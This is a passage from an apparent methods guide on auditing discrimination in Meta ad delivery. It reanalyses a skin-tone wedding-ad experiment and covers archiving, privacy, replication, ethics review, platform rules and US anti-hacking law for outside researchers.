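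So the registered finding holds under a much stricter test than the one in the paper. Six pairs chosen by two researchers can't represent all wedding photographs, but the result doesn't depend on one odd picture.

### Who saw the cropped pictures?

Cropping also changed the audience, and it did so by different amounts for the two skin tones:

| | Women, full picture | Women, cropped | Aged 45 or over, full picture | Aged 45 or over, cropped |
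|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 84% | 39% | 9% | 26% |
| Dark skin | 80% | 53% | 11% | 19% |

The cropped light-skin ads therefore went to an older and more male audience than the cropped dark-skin ads. Sehgal and Svirsky acknowledge that the higher like rate could come from the viewers' taste, from Meta's choice of viewers, or from both.

A made-up example shows how delivery could produce the whole result. Suppose some users like 40% of the ads they see and everyone else likes 10%, regardless of skin tone. If the frequent likers made up 28% of the audience for both full pictures, each picture would have a like rate of 18.4%. If they made up 69% of the audience for the cropped light-skin pictures and 47% for the cropped dark-skin ones, the like rates would be 30.7% and 24.1%. These rates are almost exactly the published ones.

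The researchers tried adjusting for age and gender, which reduced the gap from 6.4 to 5.6 points. This can't settle the matter, because, as Braun and Schwartz warn, Meta also selects viewers on hidden characteristics. (The text and the table also disagree about gender. The text associates women with more likes, but the table has women liking the ads 3.2 points less often.)

The racial mix of the viewers would matter most here, but Meta doesn't report it. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues measured it on Facebook with the voter-record method in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022). Their ads showed software-generated faces that differed in apparent race, age or gender but not in features such as clothing and expression. On average, the audience was 81% Black for ads with Black adult faces and 50% Black for ads with white adult faces.

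If Meta treated the wedding ads similarly, the dark-skin pictures reached many more Black viewers than the light-skin ones. That might have hidden or created part of a penalty, depending on how often those viewers tap Like. Kaplan and colleagues also found that pictures of younger women went disproportionately to men aged 55 and over. Close crops of bridal skin may have too, though the published data are not enough to confirm it.

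The registered test therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. With these pictures, this objective and Meta's delivery, showing more skin raised the like rate less when the skin was dark. The experiment does not establish whether individual viewers discriminated. As Sehgal and Svirsky point out, it also cannot separate a reaction to skin tone from a reaction to race.

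### Did the effect persist in later runs?

The researchers reused the same 24 pictures in three exploratory runs. They placed the ads separately in each of the 50 states, tested Meta's budget tool by switching it on and off, and, in a later version of the paper, repeated the experiment in Brazil. The ads that ran with the budget tool off effectively repeat the main experiment on a small scale, although the researchers don't present them that way.

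| Run | Status | Gap in points (95% confidence interval) | Picture sets with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Registered | 6.6 (4.8 to 8.4) | 6 of 6 |
| Budget tool off | Exploratory | 4.0 (0.2 to 7.7) | 4 of 6 |
| 50 states | Exploratory | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.9) | Not published |
| Brazil | Exploratory | 1.3 (0.5 to 2.1) | 4 of 6 |

These intervals treat viewers as independent, so they are too narrow. Even so, every later gap is smaller than the registered one.

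The state run is the most interesting because it might have separated viewers' taste from ad delivery. It used 1,200 ads, and Meta unexpectedly warned that it could not optimise so many at once. Sehgal and Svirsky therefore treat the run as having audience optimisation turned off. They write that the effect "persists", since cropping raised the like rate by 12% for light skin and lowered it by 0.8% for dark skin.

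The effect does persist in the sense that the gap is still positive, but it is only a quarter of its former size. Likes were rarer in the state run (12% of viewers, compared with 22%), which would shrink any gap measured in points. But the relative effect also halved. Cropping helped the light-skin pictures 27% more than the dark-skin ones in the main run and 13% more in the state run. (The unrounded fall for dark skin is 1.7%, not 0.8%.)

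One would expect a drop of this size if Meta's optimisation had produced much of the original gap. But the state run also reached different people, so the drop isn't proof.

It is also doubtful that Meta had turned anything off. Social Media Today's *Facebook Announces New Limits on How Many Ads Pages Can Run Concurrently* gives Facebook's explanation for the limits: when an advertiser has too many ads, each runs less often, so fewer get through the learning phase, in which the system learns whom to show them to. In the state run, the average ad reached only 36 people, so the software would have had little chance to learn from their reactions, but it could still have analysed the pictures.

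Something still seems to have distinguished the ads. On equal budgets, the cropped dark-skin pictures reached 11,488 people and the cropped light-skin ones reached 7,783, a larger difference than in the main run.

A small advertiser could not easily repeat this run in the same form. AdExchanger's *Facebook To Start Capping Ad Volume In The Name Of Performance* describes a limit of 250 ads at once for a page that spends less than $100,000 in its busiest month. Meta introduced the limit in early 2021, according to its developer page *Ad Volume*.

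Sehgal and Svirsky also used the state run to map racial attitudes. The gap ranged from +21 points in Pennsylvania to −10 in Wisconsin, and was positive in 30 states and negative in 19. Each state had only about 870 viewers divided among four kinds of ad, so chance alone would give the state gaps a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The actual figure is 6.1, so more than half of the variance could be noise. The measure had little correlation with surveys and other measures of prejudice. A measure this noisy would correlate poorly with almost anything, though the researchers suggest that each measure captures something different.

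In Brazil the same budget reached 131,219 people, nearly four times as many as in the United States. The later version of the paper presents the result as a sign that the findings hold across regions. The pooled gap is positive, but the average of the six picture sets' gaps is −0.7 points, mostly because the holding-hands set has a gap of −12.8. The light-skin pictures had a higher like rate overall, at 15.8% compared with 13.4%, but like rate was not the registered measure.

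The Brazilian regression also reports a standard error of 0.000 for the gap, while the simple formula gives 0.004. An estimate from six sets of photographs can't be that precise. The reported error is probably so small because it was clustered by too few groups.

### How much does darker skin cost an advertiser?

According to the abstract, an advertiser who spends $1,000 on light-skin pictures would have to spend $1,159 to get the same engagement with dark-skin ones. In the text, Sehgal and Svirsky describe the penalty as 11.59%. These figures don't agree, because adding 11.59% to $1,000 gives $1,116.

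The percentage comes from the like rates for all the light-skin ads (23.1%) and all the dark-skin ads (20.7%), since 23.1 / 20.7 = 1.1159. With unrounded rates, the percentage is 11.7%.

The 11.59% penalty is per viewer. It is also the penalty per dollar only if reaching a viewer costs the same for both kinds of picture. In the conference draft, the researchers called this their "key assumption" and justified it by saying that Meta controls how many people see each ad. The later version keeps the figure but omits the explanation.

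The experiment's own data contradict the assumption. Every ad had the same budget, but the dark-skin ads reached 17,635 people and the light-skin ads 16,784, so viewers of the dark-skin ads were about 5% cheaper. If every ad spent its full budget, the comparison is simply one of likes:

**3,880 / 3,650 = 1.063**

The penalty is then about 6%, or $1,063 instead of $1,000. The paper doesn't list what each ad in the main run spent, but it does for the budget-tool test. With the tool off, the light-skin ads got 1,273 likes for $124.52 and the dark-skin ads got 1,227 likes for $124.40, so the dark-skin ads cost 3.6% more per like. The paper's method would have given a penalty of 12.3% for the same ads.

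Even the 6% depends heavily on one set of pictures. The light-skin ads got 230 more likes in total, and 193 of those came from the racerback dress set. Without that set, the difference falls to 1.4%. In the torso and V-back sets, the dark-skin ads got more likes for the same budget, and in Brazil they got more overall (9,588 compared with 9,375).

So the evidence for a cost penalty is weak, though it is strong for the registered gap. Sehgal and Svirsky also caution that a picture with fewer likes might still bring a photographer more customers.

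### Where the budget tool sent the money

Meta offers a tool that moves an advertiser's budget toward the ads that seem to be performing best. Sehgal and Svirsky spent about $249 on the pictures with the tool off and the same amount with it on. Each kind of ad received a quarter of the money when the tool was off. With it on, the light-skin pictures received $159.43 (64%) and the dark-skin ones $89.70 (36%).

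They conclude that the tool amplifies viewers' bias, and report that the change in spending is highly significant. But they analyzed amounts of money with a chi-squared test, which is meant for counts of separate events, so the result depends on the unit of currency. The difference has a p-value below 0.001 when spending is counted in dollars, but it would not be significant if spending were counted in units of ten dollars.

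The researchers were also puzzled that the tool favoured full pictures, which have lower like rates than cropped ones. The published counts offer an explanation. Full pictures were cheaper to show, so with the tool off they got more likes per dollar (1,305 likes, compared with 1,195 for cropped pictures, on equal spending). The tool seems to have followed this measure closely:

| Picture set | Most likes with the tool off | Most money with the tool on |
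|---|---|---|
| Torso | Full dark (107; full light had 104) | Full light, 82% |
| Holding flowers | Full light (133) | Full light, 66% |
| Holding hands | Cropped dark (88) | Cropped dark, 47% |
| Keyhole dress | Full light (128; full dark had 126) | Full light, 65% |
| Racerback dress | Cropped light (238) | Cropped light, 78% |
| V-back dress | Full dark (98) | Full dark, 74% |

In five of the six sets, the tool gave the most money to the ad that had earned the most likes on an equal budget. The exception, the torso set, was close to a tie. The tool also got the advertiser 3,308 likes instead of 2,500 for the same spending.

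Each set therefore had one big winner, and a tiny lead could decide which picture it was. A light-skin picture won four sets and a dark-skin picture won two. With each set counted as one observation, light-skin pictures received 64% of spending on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 88%. The tool can certainly magnify a small difference in performance, but six sets are too few to show that it generally favours lighter skin.

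## What should be archived, and what can others do with it?

Sehgal and Svirsky published enough counts for others to recheck their main result, but not the number of trial ads or the amount spent on each ad in the main experiment. Auditors have to think about keeping such records while the ads are still running, because most of the evidence is in a private account and some of it, such as an on-screen warning, soon disappears.

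### The files for two course ads

Suppose the researcher has now run the bookkeeping and electrician ads from the registered plan. A usable archive would contain the following:

| Item | What to keep | What a stranger can check |
|---|---|---|
| Creatives | Image files, text, links and a copy of the page each link opened | Whether the ads differed only in the course |
| Settings | Objective, budget, bidding and declared ad category, exported from the account | Whether the two ads had matched settings |
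| Audience | The method and code for building it, and the size of each group | Whether the audience was balanced, and how to build another like it |
| Times | Approval, start, pauses and stop, with the time zone | Whether the ads ran together, and after the plan's time stamp |
| Delivery | Untouched dashboard exports by hour and group | Whether the published results follow from the counts |
| Spending | The amount for each ad and hour | Whether equal budgets led to equal spending |
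| Rejections and warnings | The wording, the time and the researcher's response | Whether the researcher had a fair reason to drop an ad |
| Screenshots | Dated images of every set-up page | Which options existed, and what Meta called them |
| Code | Every step from the raw exports to the published numbers | Where an error crept in |
| Plan and deviations | The registered plan and a dated list of changes | Which results were confirmatory |
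| Full list of ads | Every ad in the account, including trial runs | Whether the researcher reported only the best pairs |

Omitting one setting from an archive can make an experiment impossible to understand. In their 2025 evaluation of Meta's balancing system, Imana and colleagues switched the system on for one of two otherwise identical ads by declaring it to be about housing. Without this field, an archive would contain pairs of identical ads with different audiences and no explanation.

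The same experiment shows why hourly exports are useful. The balancing system began to take effect only after a few hours, so a 24-hour total mixes delivery from before and after that point, which hourly counts could separate. The researcher should also export daily reach, because it can't be calculated by summing hourly reach. Someone who sees an ad at 9 a.m. and again at 4 p.m. counts in both hours but only once in the day.

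Every column also needs a plain description. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) documents a large collection of headline tests from the media company Upworthy. The "significance" column in that data doesn't measure statistical significance, and Upworthy's engineers kept changing its formula. Matias and colleagues learned this by interviewing former staff. An outside auditor can't interview Meta's engineers, so it makes sense to save Meta's published definition of each measure on the day of the experiment.

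### What to leave out

Researchers should not publish the lists of people they upload. North Carolina's voter records are already public, but a released list would put thousands of names, addresses and races in one convenient file, and people would remain in it after leaving the state's register.

Researchers can publish the sampling code instead of the list. The code should come with the date of the voter file, the number of people in each group and the random seed, the number that makes a random draw repeatable. Each of the 2025 lists, for example, contained 7,500 people from each of four combinations of race and gender. With these details, anyone who has the same copy of the voter file can regenerate the list. Researchers can also publish a digital fingerprint of the whole list, a short code that almost certainly changes if any character does, so that others can confirm they have the right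 one. Fingerprinting each name separately would be unsafe, because anyone could compute the fingerprint of every voter in the state and look for matches.

Meta gives advertisers totals rather than names, which partly protects viewers' privacy, but fine breakdowns weaken that protection. If an export shows one click at 3 a.m. from a woman over 65 in a small county, her neighbours may guess who she is. The researcher can publish hourly counts by gender and daily counts by region without combining the two, and can merge small groups. If a small count is deleted but the total remains, a reader can recover the count by subtraction. Screenshots also need checking, because comments under an ad show names and faces.

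Removing names from individual records often fails to hide people's identities. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. AOL released search logs without names, and the *New York Times* still found some of the people. An analyst matched New York taxi records with paparazzi photographs and worked out where celebrities had gone and how much they had tipped.

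The Upworthy archive avoids this risk by giving only the number of viewers and clicks for each headline, but this means nobody can tell whether the same person took part in several tests.

### Two public data pages

The USC and Princeton researchers who audited job ads, education ads and Meta's balancing system have a data page for each study. *Research Outputs from Auditing for Discrimination in Job Ad Delivery* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann) lists the ads from the 2021 audit by figure, with one group for the comparison of Facebook with LinkedIn and another for the comparison of campaign objectives on Facebook. *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* (Imana, Shen and colleagues) does the same for the 2025 study, with separate groups for the race tests, the gender tests and two further experiments. Both pages also have a section for experiment data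 and a contact for the researchers.

With this layout, anyone who doubts a figure can go straight to the ads behind it. Counts for each ad also allow new analyses. In the 2025 race tests, the baseline was the average of the 18 ads that Meta's system had balanced, so each of those ads counted toward its own baseline, which makes the balancing look slightly better than it was. Another researcher could instead compare each creative with the average of the other five. If a creative's three runs all gave the same result, their distance from the baseline would grow by a fifth, so a gap of 4.5 points would become 5.4.

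Organising the list by figure also has a drawback, because it covers only the ads that reached the paper. Neither page has a heading for trial runs, rejected ads, analysis code, a registered plan or deviations, so a visitor has to search the data files to find out whether they include any of these. A full list of the account's ads would be the most useful addition.

The terms of access have varied. ANT (2021), the research group that hosts the pages, announced that the data from the job-ad audit were available on request. ANT's *new conference best paper “External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts…”* (2025) describes all the data from the later study as "publicly available to researchers". ANT also has a general request page for its datasets. A request is a small obstacle, but it makes access depend on somebody answering, perhaps years after the students on the project have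 left. A copy in a permanent public repository would be available without a request.

### When a repeat gives a different answer

A reproduction repeats an analysis on the same data, and a replication repeats the experiment to get new data. A reproduction that uses the same code should give the same numbers. If it doesn't, someone has made a mistake or left out a step. A replication on an advertising platform, however, can fail even if nobody has made a mistake.

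Suppose the researcher finds that the bookkeeping ad's audience is 8 points more female than the electrician ad's, on average. A year later another team runs the same ads and finds a gap of 2 points. One team may have made an error, Meta may have changed its system, or the competing ads and the users online may have been different that week.

The second team should start by checking the first team's files, which costs nothing. If the code and exports don't produce the 8 points, that may explain why the two teams' results differ. The archived settings and screenshots can also show that the experiments themselves differed, for example because Meta had replaced an objective with a similar one.

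Repeated runs show how much results vary from one auction to the next. Suppose each experiment used ten regions, and the regional gaps in each had a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of each average is 2/√10 = 0.63 points, and the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.89 points. A drop of 6 points is nearly seven times that, so luck in individual regions can't explain it. But if each team ran all its ads on a single day, the ten regions shared that day's conditions, such as a big sale that raised the price of reaching women. Runs on several days, spread over a few weeks, would show how much results vary from day to day.

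The second team should also use fresh audiences, because Meta may have learned from the first experiment which people click on these ads. New random draws from the same voter file avoid this problem while keeping the audiences comparable.

A team can detect changes to the system by rerunning the same few pairs of ads every few months. If the gap stays near 8 points until May and drops to 2 in June, a change at Meta becomes more likely than an error. The team can then compare the date with Meta's announcements. For example, Imana and colleagues included insurance and financial ads in 2024 partly because Meta planned to extend its balancing system to those categories in January 2025. If Meta carried out the plan, someone who reruns the unbalanced insurance ad today may find that Meta rejects it without a declaration, and that the declared version shows less skew.

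This evidence is still circumstantial. Rival advertisers or users may have changed their behaviour in the same month.

### A 55% increase in clicks

Tests on ordinary websites are easier to repeat than tests on ad platforms, because the site's owner can assign visitors at random. One such case began with *Curvy Digital Marketing Designs* (Biswas, Abell and Chacko, 2024), which reported that rounded shapes increase clicks. In its website test, 32 of 445 visits led to a click on a square button (7.2%) and 53 of 474 led to a click on a rounded one (11.2%), an increase of 55% (p = 0.037).

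Kohavi and colleagues found this implausible. Several of them had reviewed thousands of website tests at large companies, where changes usually move the result by less than 1% and rarely by more than 2% or 3%.

The four published counts are enough to show how fragile the result was. A standard correction for small counts raises the p-value to 0.049. Without the correction, two fewer clicks on the rounded button would have made the result non-significant. With so few visits, the gap had to be at least about 3.7 percentage points, an increase of just over 50%, to be significant. If the true effect was small, the test could only miss it or greatly exaggerate it. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse.

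Kohavi and colleagues then arranged three much larger tests, and Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns*, added a fourth:

| Website | What counted | Sample | Change with rounded buttons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original start-up | Click on "Contact Us" | 919 visits | +55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | Click on any test button | 2.9 million users | +0.16% | 0.20 |
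| Obs-BYGG (Norway) | Adding to cart | 2.3 million users | +0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs (Norway) | Adding to cart | 2.0 million users | +0.73% | 0.09 |
| METRO (Russia) | Adding to cart | 7.4 million users | −0.07% | 0.83 |

Pooling the first three gives an increase of 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03% to 0.45%. A tiny benefit is possible, but even the top of that range is less than a hundredth of the original estimate.

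These tests are inexact replications. The original website no longer exists, and "Contact Us" on a start-up's site is not the same as "Add to cart" at a retail chain. Kohavi and colleagues doubt that such differences matter. They also argue that the original test was too small to be informative about effects of a realistic size, and compare it to a telescope too small to see the planet its owner claims to have found. The true effect would have to be an increase of about 40% for the original test to have a one-in-three chance of detecting it, which is the benchmark their method uses. The new tests rule out anything close to that on their own sites.

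The records of these replications are uneven. The METRO team registered its plan on OSF a month before the test began and fixed the length at 16 weeks. Kohavi (2025), in *Rounded/square corners*, registered the SeaWorld test in December 2025, five months after it ended. The entry includes digital fingerprints and a planning document that Kohavi dates to May, before the test. The fingerprints would reveal any change to the document since its upload in December, but they can't prove that it existed in May.

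Kohavi and colleagues published summary counts and their calculations, but not records of individual users. They cite privacy and the companies' confidentiality agreements, since time-stamped records would reveal traffic and sales patterns. Three of the researchers could inspect more detailed data. Readers can therefore check the arithmetic and whether the two groups were of equal size, but must trust the team about the underlying records. An outside ad auditor, who has signed no such agreement and receives only totals, usually has less reason to withhold data.

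The pattern extends beyond buttons. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large tests of four popular website changes. All eight estimated effects were much smaller than previously claimed. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

### A fault in 7,004 headline tests

Biswas and colleagues also ran a field study on Google Ads, in which the curved ads received 65,495 impressions and the angular ones 83,331. In a website test designed to split visitors evenly, such a difference, known as a sample ratio mismatch, would be overwhelming evidence of a fault (Z = 46). On an ad platform it is weaker evidence, because the way the platform chooses viewers can produce the imbalance.

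The same check exposed a fault in the Upworthy archive. Upworthy tested several combinations of headline and image for each article and showed them to random visitors. The archive covers 32,487 of these tests, from January 2013 to April 2015, with over 538 million assignments of viewers to headlines. Before releasing it in 2021, Matias and colleagues interviewed staff, ran simulations and read the code that assigned headlines, but found no problem.

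Outside researchers Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson later noticed that some tests had suspiciously unequal numbers of viewers. Matias recounts that the team plotted the imbalance and found that it lasted from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014. It also varied with the hour a test started.

The most likely cause was a cache, an outside service that stored copies of Upworthy's pages to cope with heavy traffic. Upworthy's software chose a headline at random, but the cache then seems to have shown that version to everyone until the copy expired, so viewers who arrived in the same few minutes saw the same headline. The mix of readers also changed quickly. Upworthy's staff believed that when an article about a celebrity spread widely, the celebrity's fans could temporarily dominate a test. A headline might therefore have won because more receptive readers were on the site while it was being shown.

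Researchers could detect the fault from the viewer counts because the archive included them for every headline, even the losing ones. Reading the assignment code couldn't reveal it, because the code was correct. An archive of only the winning headlines and their click rates would have hidden the problem.

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, advise researchers to exclude all 7,004 tests from that period, 22% of the total, from any causal analysis. They kept the records, which still show what Upworthy published, and added a column that marks the affected tests. This column is called "problem" in the paper but has a longer name in the archive's documentation, which can confuse later users.

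The team also contacted seven groups that had published causal research using the archive. All seven repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. This is reassuring, though Matias points out that a finding from more than 25,000 tests would be hard to overturn by removing a few thousand. A finding from a handful of headlines tested in autumn 2013 would have been easier to overturn, and most ad audits are closer to that size.

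Matias and colleagues also divided the archive at random into an exploratory set of 4,873 tests, a confirmatory set of 22,743 and a reserve of 4,871. Researchers could look for patterns in the first set, submit an analysis plan for peer review and then test the patterns on data they hadn't seen. This makes a form of pre-registration possible even though the experiments are over. An audit with ten pairs of ads is too small to divide this way, but several teams could pool their archives and divide the combined data.

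## What legal, ethical and practical limits does an outside researcher meet?

An ethics board has to approve the project, and Meta has to accept the advertiser and both course ads, before there is any data to archive. The researcher also needs to know whether the test could lead to a lawsuit and how small an effect it can detect with the available budget.

### Why ethics boards usually allow test ads

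US universities review research on people under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. It applies when researchers obtain information about living people by interacting with them, or obtain private information that identifies them. Someone who buys the course ads receives only totals, such as the number of women reached in Raleigh, and not the viewers' identities.

Ethics boards don't all reason the same way about audits. Boards classed the 2019 Facebook study by Ali and colleagues and the 2021 job-ad audit by Imana and colleagues as exempt, a category for low-risk research. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (Matias, Hounsel and Feamster, 2021) tested whether Facebook and Google wrongly blocked harmless ads as political before the 2018 US midterm elections. The board reviewing that study decided that the Common Rule didn't apply, because findings about two companies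 at one moment were not generalizable knowledge. This is an odd reason, since researchers publish audits so that others can learn from them.

Light ethics review makes most sense when the platform is the object of study. Sehgal and Svirsky used wedding ads to measure how viewers respond to skin colour, and a review board could reasonably ask more questions about an experiment like that.

### The harm a test ad can do

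An ad for a job that doesn't exist can waste an applicant's time. Even a truthful ad takes up people's attention. The wedding ads reached 34,419 people, and if each person looked for two seconds, that adds up to about 19 hours. Each time an ad is shown, it also displaces the ad that came second in the auction, which might have been for a real vacancy.

Most teams therefore advertise something real. Every ad in the 2021 audit linked to a real job, and Ali and colleagues linked their ads to real sites on the same subject. In the 2024 education-ad audit, Imana and colleagues used equal numbers of Black and white people, though their method didn't require it, so that the audit would not discriminate.

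Ads for real opportunities can still harm the people who see them. Some of the education audit's ads promoted for-profit colleges, whose graduates often do poorly, or universities that had faced legal scrutiny. When Meta steered those ads toward Black users, the researchers were paying for a little of the harm they were documenting. The scale was small compared with the colleges' own advertising, but a review board should still consider that harm.

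Linking to a neutral page would be kinder to voters, but Meta's software reads the linked page and may change who sees the ad. The 2019 study of political ads avoided this problem by showing the software a campaign's page while sending people to an official voting site. This protected voters but misled Meta about the ad's destination, a practice called cloaking that Meta forbids.

Legal and ethical risks kept Matias and colleagues from testing whether the platforms let through political ads that they should have stopped. The test would have required running real campaign ads, which could have influenced voters, and US law bars tax-exempt universities from campaigning for candidates. The study could therefore detect only the opposite mistake, stopping ads that should have been allowed.

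### Getting past the platform

Meta can reject an experiment without giving a reason. PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90%* (2026) quotes Meta's advertising standards, in which the company reserves "the right to reject, approve or remove any ad for any reason". The reasons can include a conflict with Meta's competitive position.

Mistaken blocking is a more common problem. In the 2018 test, seven people posted 477 ads for national parks, Veterans Day parades and albums by musicians who shared a candidate's surname. Google blocked none of its 239 ads, and Facebook blocked 10 of 238 (4.2%). At Facebook's rate, a 24-ad experiment would have a 64% chance of losing at least one ad. The researchers chose ads that software might mistake for political ones, so the rate for course ads is probably lower.

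Identity checks can expose the people running a test. Both companies made election advertisers prove who they were and published their names. Matias and colleagues had planned to put their testers through this process, but dropped the idea when they realised it would reveal who the testers were. In the EU, every advertiser must name the organisation behind an ad and, if different, whoever paid for it.

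Advertisers of jobs, housing and credit must also label their ads. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), a study of two Facebook tools that find people similar to an advertiser's customers, applied the label to its job ads. Since 2023, the label has also activated Meta's balancing system. A researcher who omits the label from a job ad to observe delivery without that system breaks the rules. Imana and colleagues avoided breaking them in their 2025 evaluation by using ads that didn't need a label.

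Platforms commonly ban false accounts and automated data collection. TikTok's terms allowed non-commercial collection in 2021, but by the end of 2022 they banned it for any purpose. Ad buyers can mostly avoid breaking these rules by using the official reporting tools, as the 2021 job-ad team did, but researchers who record what users see often can't. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), which collected ads shown to paid volunteers, acknowledged that Facebook prohibited its method and argued that the public benefit outweighed the risk to the company.

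Asking for permission may not help. One researcher asked a large platform whether automated data collection was acceptable and received a friendly yes. When the researcher asked for confirmation to show a journal, the platform's lawyers advised against giving it.

The most likely penalty is losing the account. Advertisers on Facebook manage ads through a personal profile, so a banned researcher can lose the profile, the ads and the only copy of the results. This is another reason to export the counts every hour.

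### The NYU Ad Observatory

The best-known ban involved researchers who collected ads rather than running test ads. In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others at New York University launched the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them. Facebook's public ad archive left out this targeting information.

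In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the team stop collecting data, but the team refused. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its ad archive tools and to CrowdTangle, a service for tracking public posts.

Facebook gave privacy as its reason. It objected that the extension collected information about users who had not installed it or agreed to take part, and it cited its obligations under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) privacy order. That order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had harvested data from millions of users' friends.

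The researchers answered that the "users" who hadn't agreed were advertisers, whose names already appear on their ads, and that the extension didn't collect posts from friends. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had examined the extension's code and supported the researchers. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

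The researchers had the stronger argument, because the precedent Facebook cited involved private people's data and their own work mainly involved advertisers. But that did not oblige Facebook to restore the accounts. Around the same time, AlgorithmWatch ended a volunteer study of Instagram, saying that Facebook had threatened it with legal action.

### What US courts have decided

Researchers have most feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986. It punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorized access. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, creating a fake profile to test for discrimination could be a crime.

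In 2016, four researchers and a media organisation challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Two of the researchers, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring sites. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (March 2020), a federal judge in Washington, DC read the law narrowly and held that breaking a public website's terms is not by itself a crime under it. The judge then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced the threat of prosecution. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, because it came from a trial court.

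*Van Buren v. United States* (June 2021) carries much more weight because the Supreme Court decided it, but the case did not involve research. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database, which his department's policy prohibited. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the anti-hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database and the law doesn't cover improper motives. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as certain files or databases. The majority observed that a broader reading could criminalise using a pseudonym on Facebook.

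This reasoning helps auditors, but a footnote left open whether only technical barriers such as passwords put an area off limits, or whether a contract can too. And an earlier appeals court decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), held that a company violated the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. *Problematic Advertising* treats the hacking question as settled for content that a person could also collect by hand. That is probably right for most projects, but it is a less safe assumption for one that has received such a letter.

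Prosecution is unlikely. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough to justify charges.

Neither *Sandvig* nor *Van Buren* resolved the separate issue of breach of contract. A researcher who opens an ad account agrees to the platform's terms, and the platform can sue over a breach for damages or a court order even if no crime took place. The data company hiQ Labs largely won its argument that collecting public LinkedIn profiles wasn't hacking. But in November 2022 a judge found that its scraping and fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

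A university audit costs the platform little, so damages would probably be small, but defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a researcher who wins. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts for a report on hate speech. A judge dismissed the suit after almost eight months, finding that it was an attempt to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A doctoral student on a temporary visa has much more to lose than a tenured professor, who may be able to call on the university's lawyers.

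The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers from liability if they meet certain conditions. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook to add one to its terms. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US Senate bill from December 2021, would have protected automated data collection that had privacy safeguards, but that Congress didn't pass it. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has also called for changes to hacking, copyright and contract law, arguing that fear of lawsuits deters useful audits. The EU instead gives qualifying researchers certain rights of access to platform data.

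### What a small effect costs

Test ads are cheap. The published experiments with known totals cost from about $440 for the wedding ads to a little over $8,500 for the 2019 Facebook study. The wedding ads cost about 1.3 cents per person reached. Each ad in the education audit cost $50 and reached at least 1,500 people, which works out to at most 3.3 cents per person.

These budgets were enough because the effects were large. In one education test, the gap between Strayer and Colorado State was seven percentage points. The required audience grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting half the gap takes four times as many people. At 3.3 cents per person, a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level costs:

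| True gap | People per ad | Cost of one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 800 | $53 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | $290 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | $2,610 |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 | $10,450 |

These are minimum costs, because the calculation treats viewers as independent and covers only one run. Twelve pairs with a one-point gap would cost over $31,000.

A researcher can run out of people to test before running out of money. Each audience in the education audit contained 30,000 voters, so an ad could not have reached 39,200 viewers in it at any budget. North Carolina's records allow larger lists, with about 700,000 Black voters in one group of regions and 820,000 in the other. But every large test uses up people whom a later test would need as a fresh audience.

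Small gaps can matter on a platform with billions of users. If an ad reaches ten million people, a gap of half a percentage point is 50,000 people. The platform can measure such a gap from its own records at almost no extra cost, while an outside researcher has to pay for every observation.

Minimum budgets also make it harder to run many small tests. The 2018 policy test budgeted one US dollar, Canadian dollar or pound a day for each ad. Google's Demand Gen campaigns, an automated format, have required at least $5 a day since April 2026, according to the company's *Feature deprecations and unversioned changes*. A two-day test of 239 separate campaigns in that format would need at least $2,390.

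### When the settings disappear

A paired-ad experiment works because the researcher can give two ads the same audience, bidding rule and placement, and knows what viewers will see. If software makes these choices separately for each ad, the experiment changes more than one thing at a time.

Meta's audience settings can limit a researcher's control over who sees an ad. Farah and Jain (2026) announce in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* that, from July 29, the new version of Meta's programming interface turns on Advantage+ audience by default for housing, job and finance ads with broad targeting. It can treat the advertiser's targeting choices as suggestions and show the ad to other people. Advertisers who set firm limits must state whether they want it on or off. A researcher using voter lists should turn it off, because the lists can't show the race of a viewer in Charlotte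 who isn't on them.

The same release removed an estimate of how many people in a target audience use the platform each day, and Meta offers no replacement. A researcher could have requested the estimate separately for men and women as a rough guide to the baseline.

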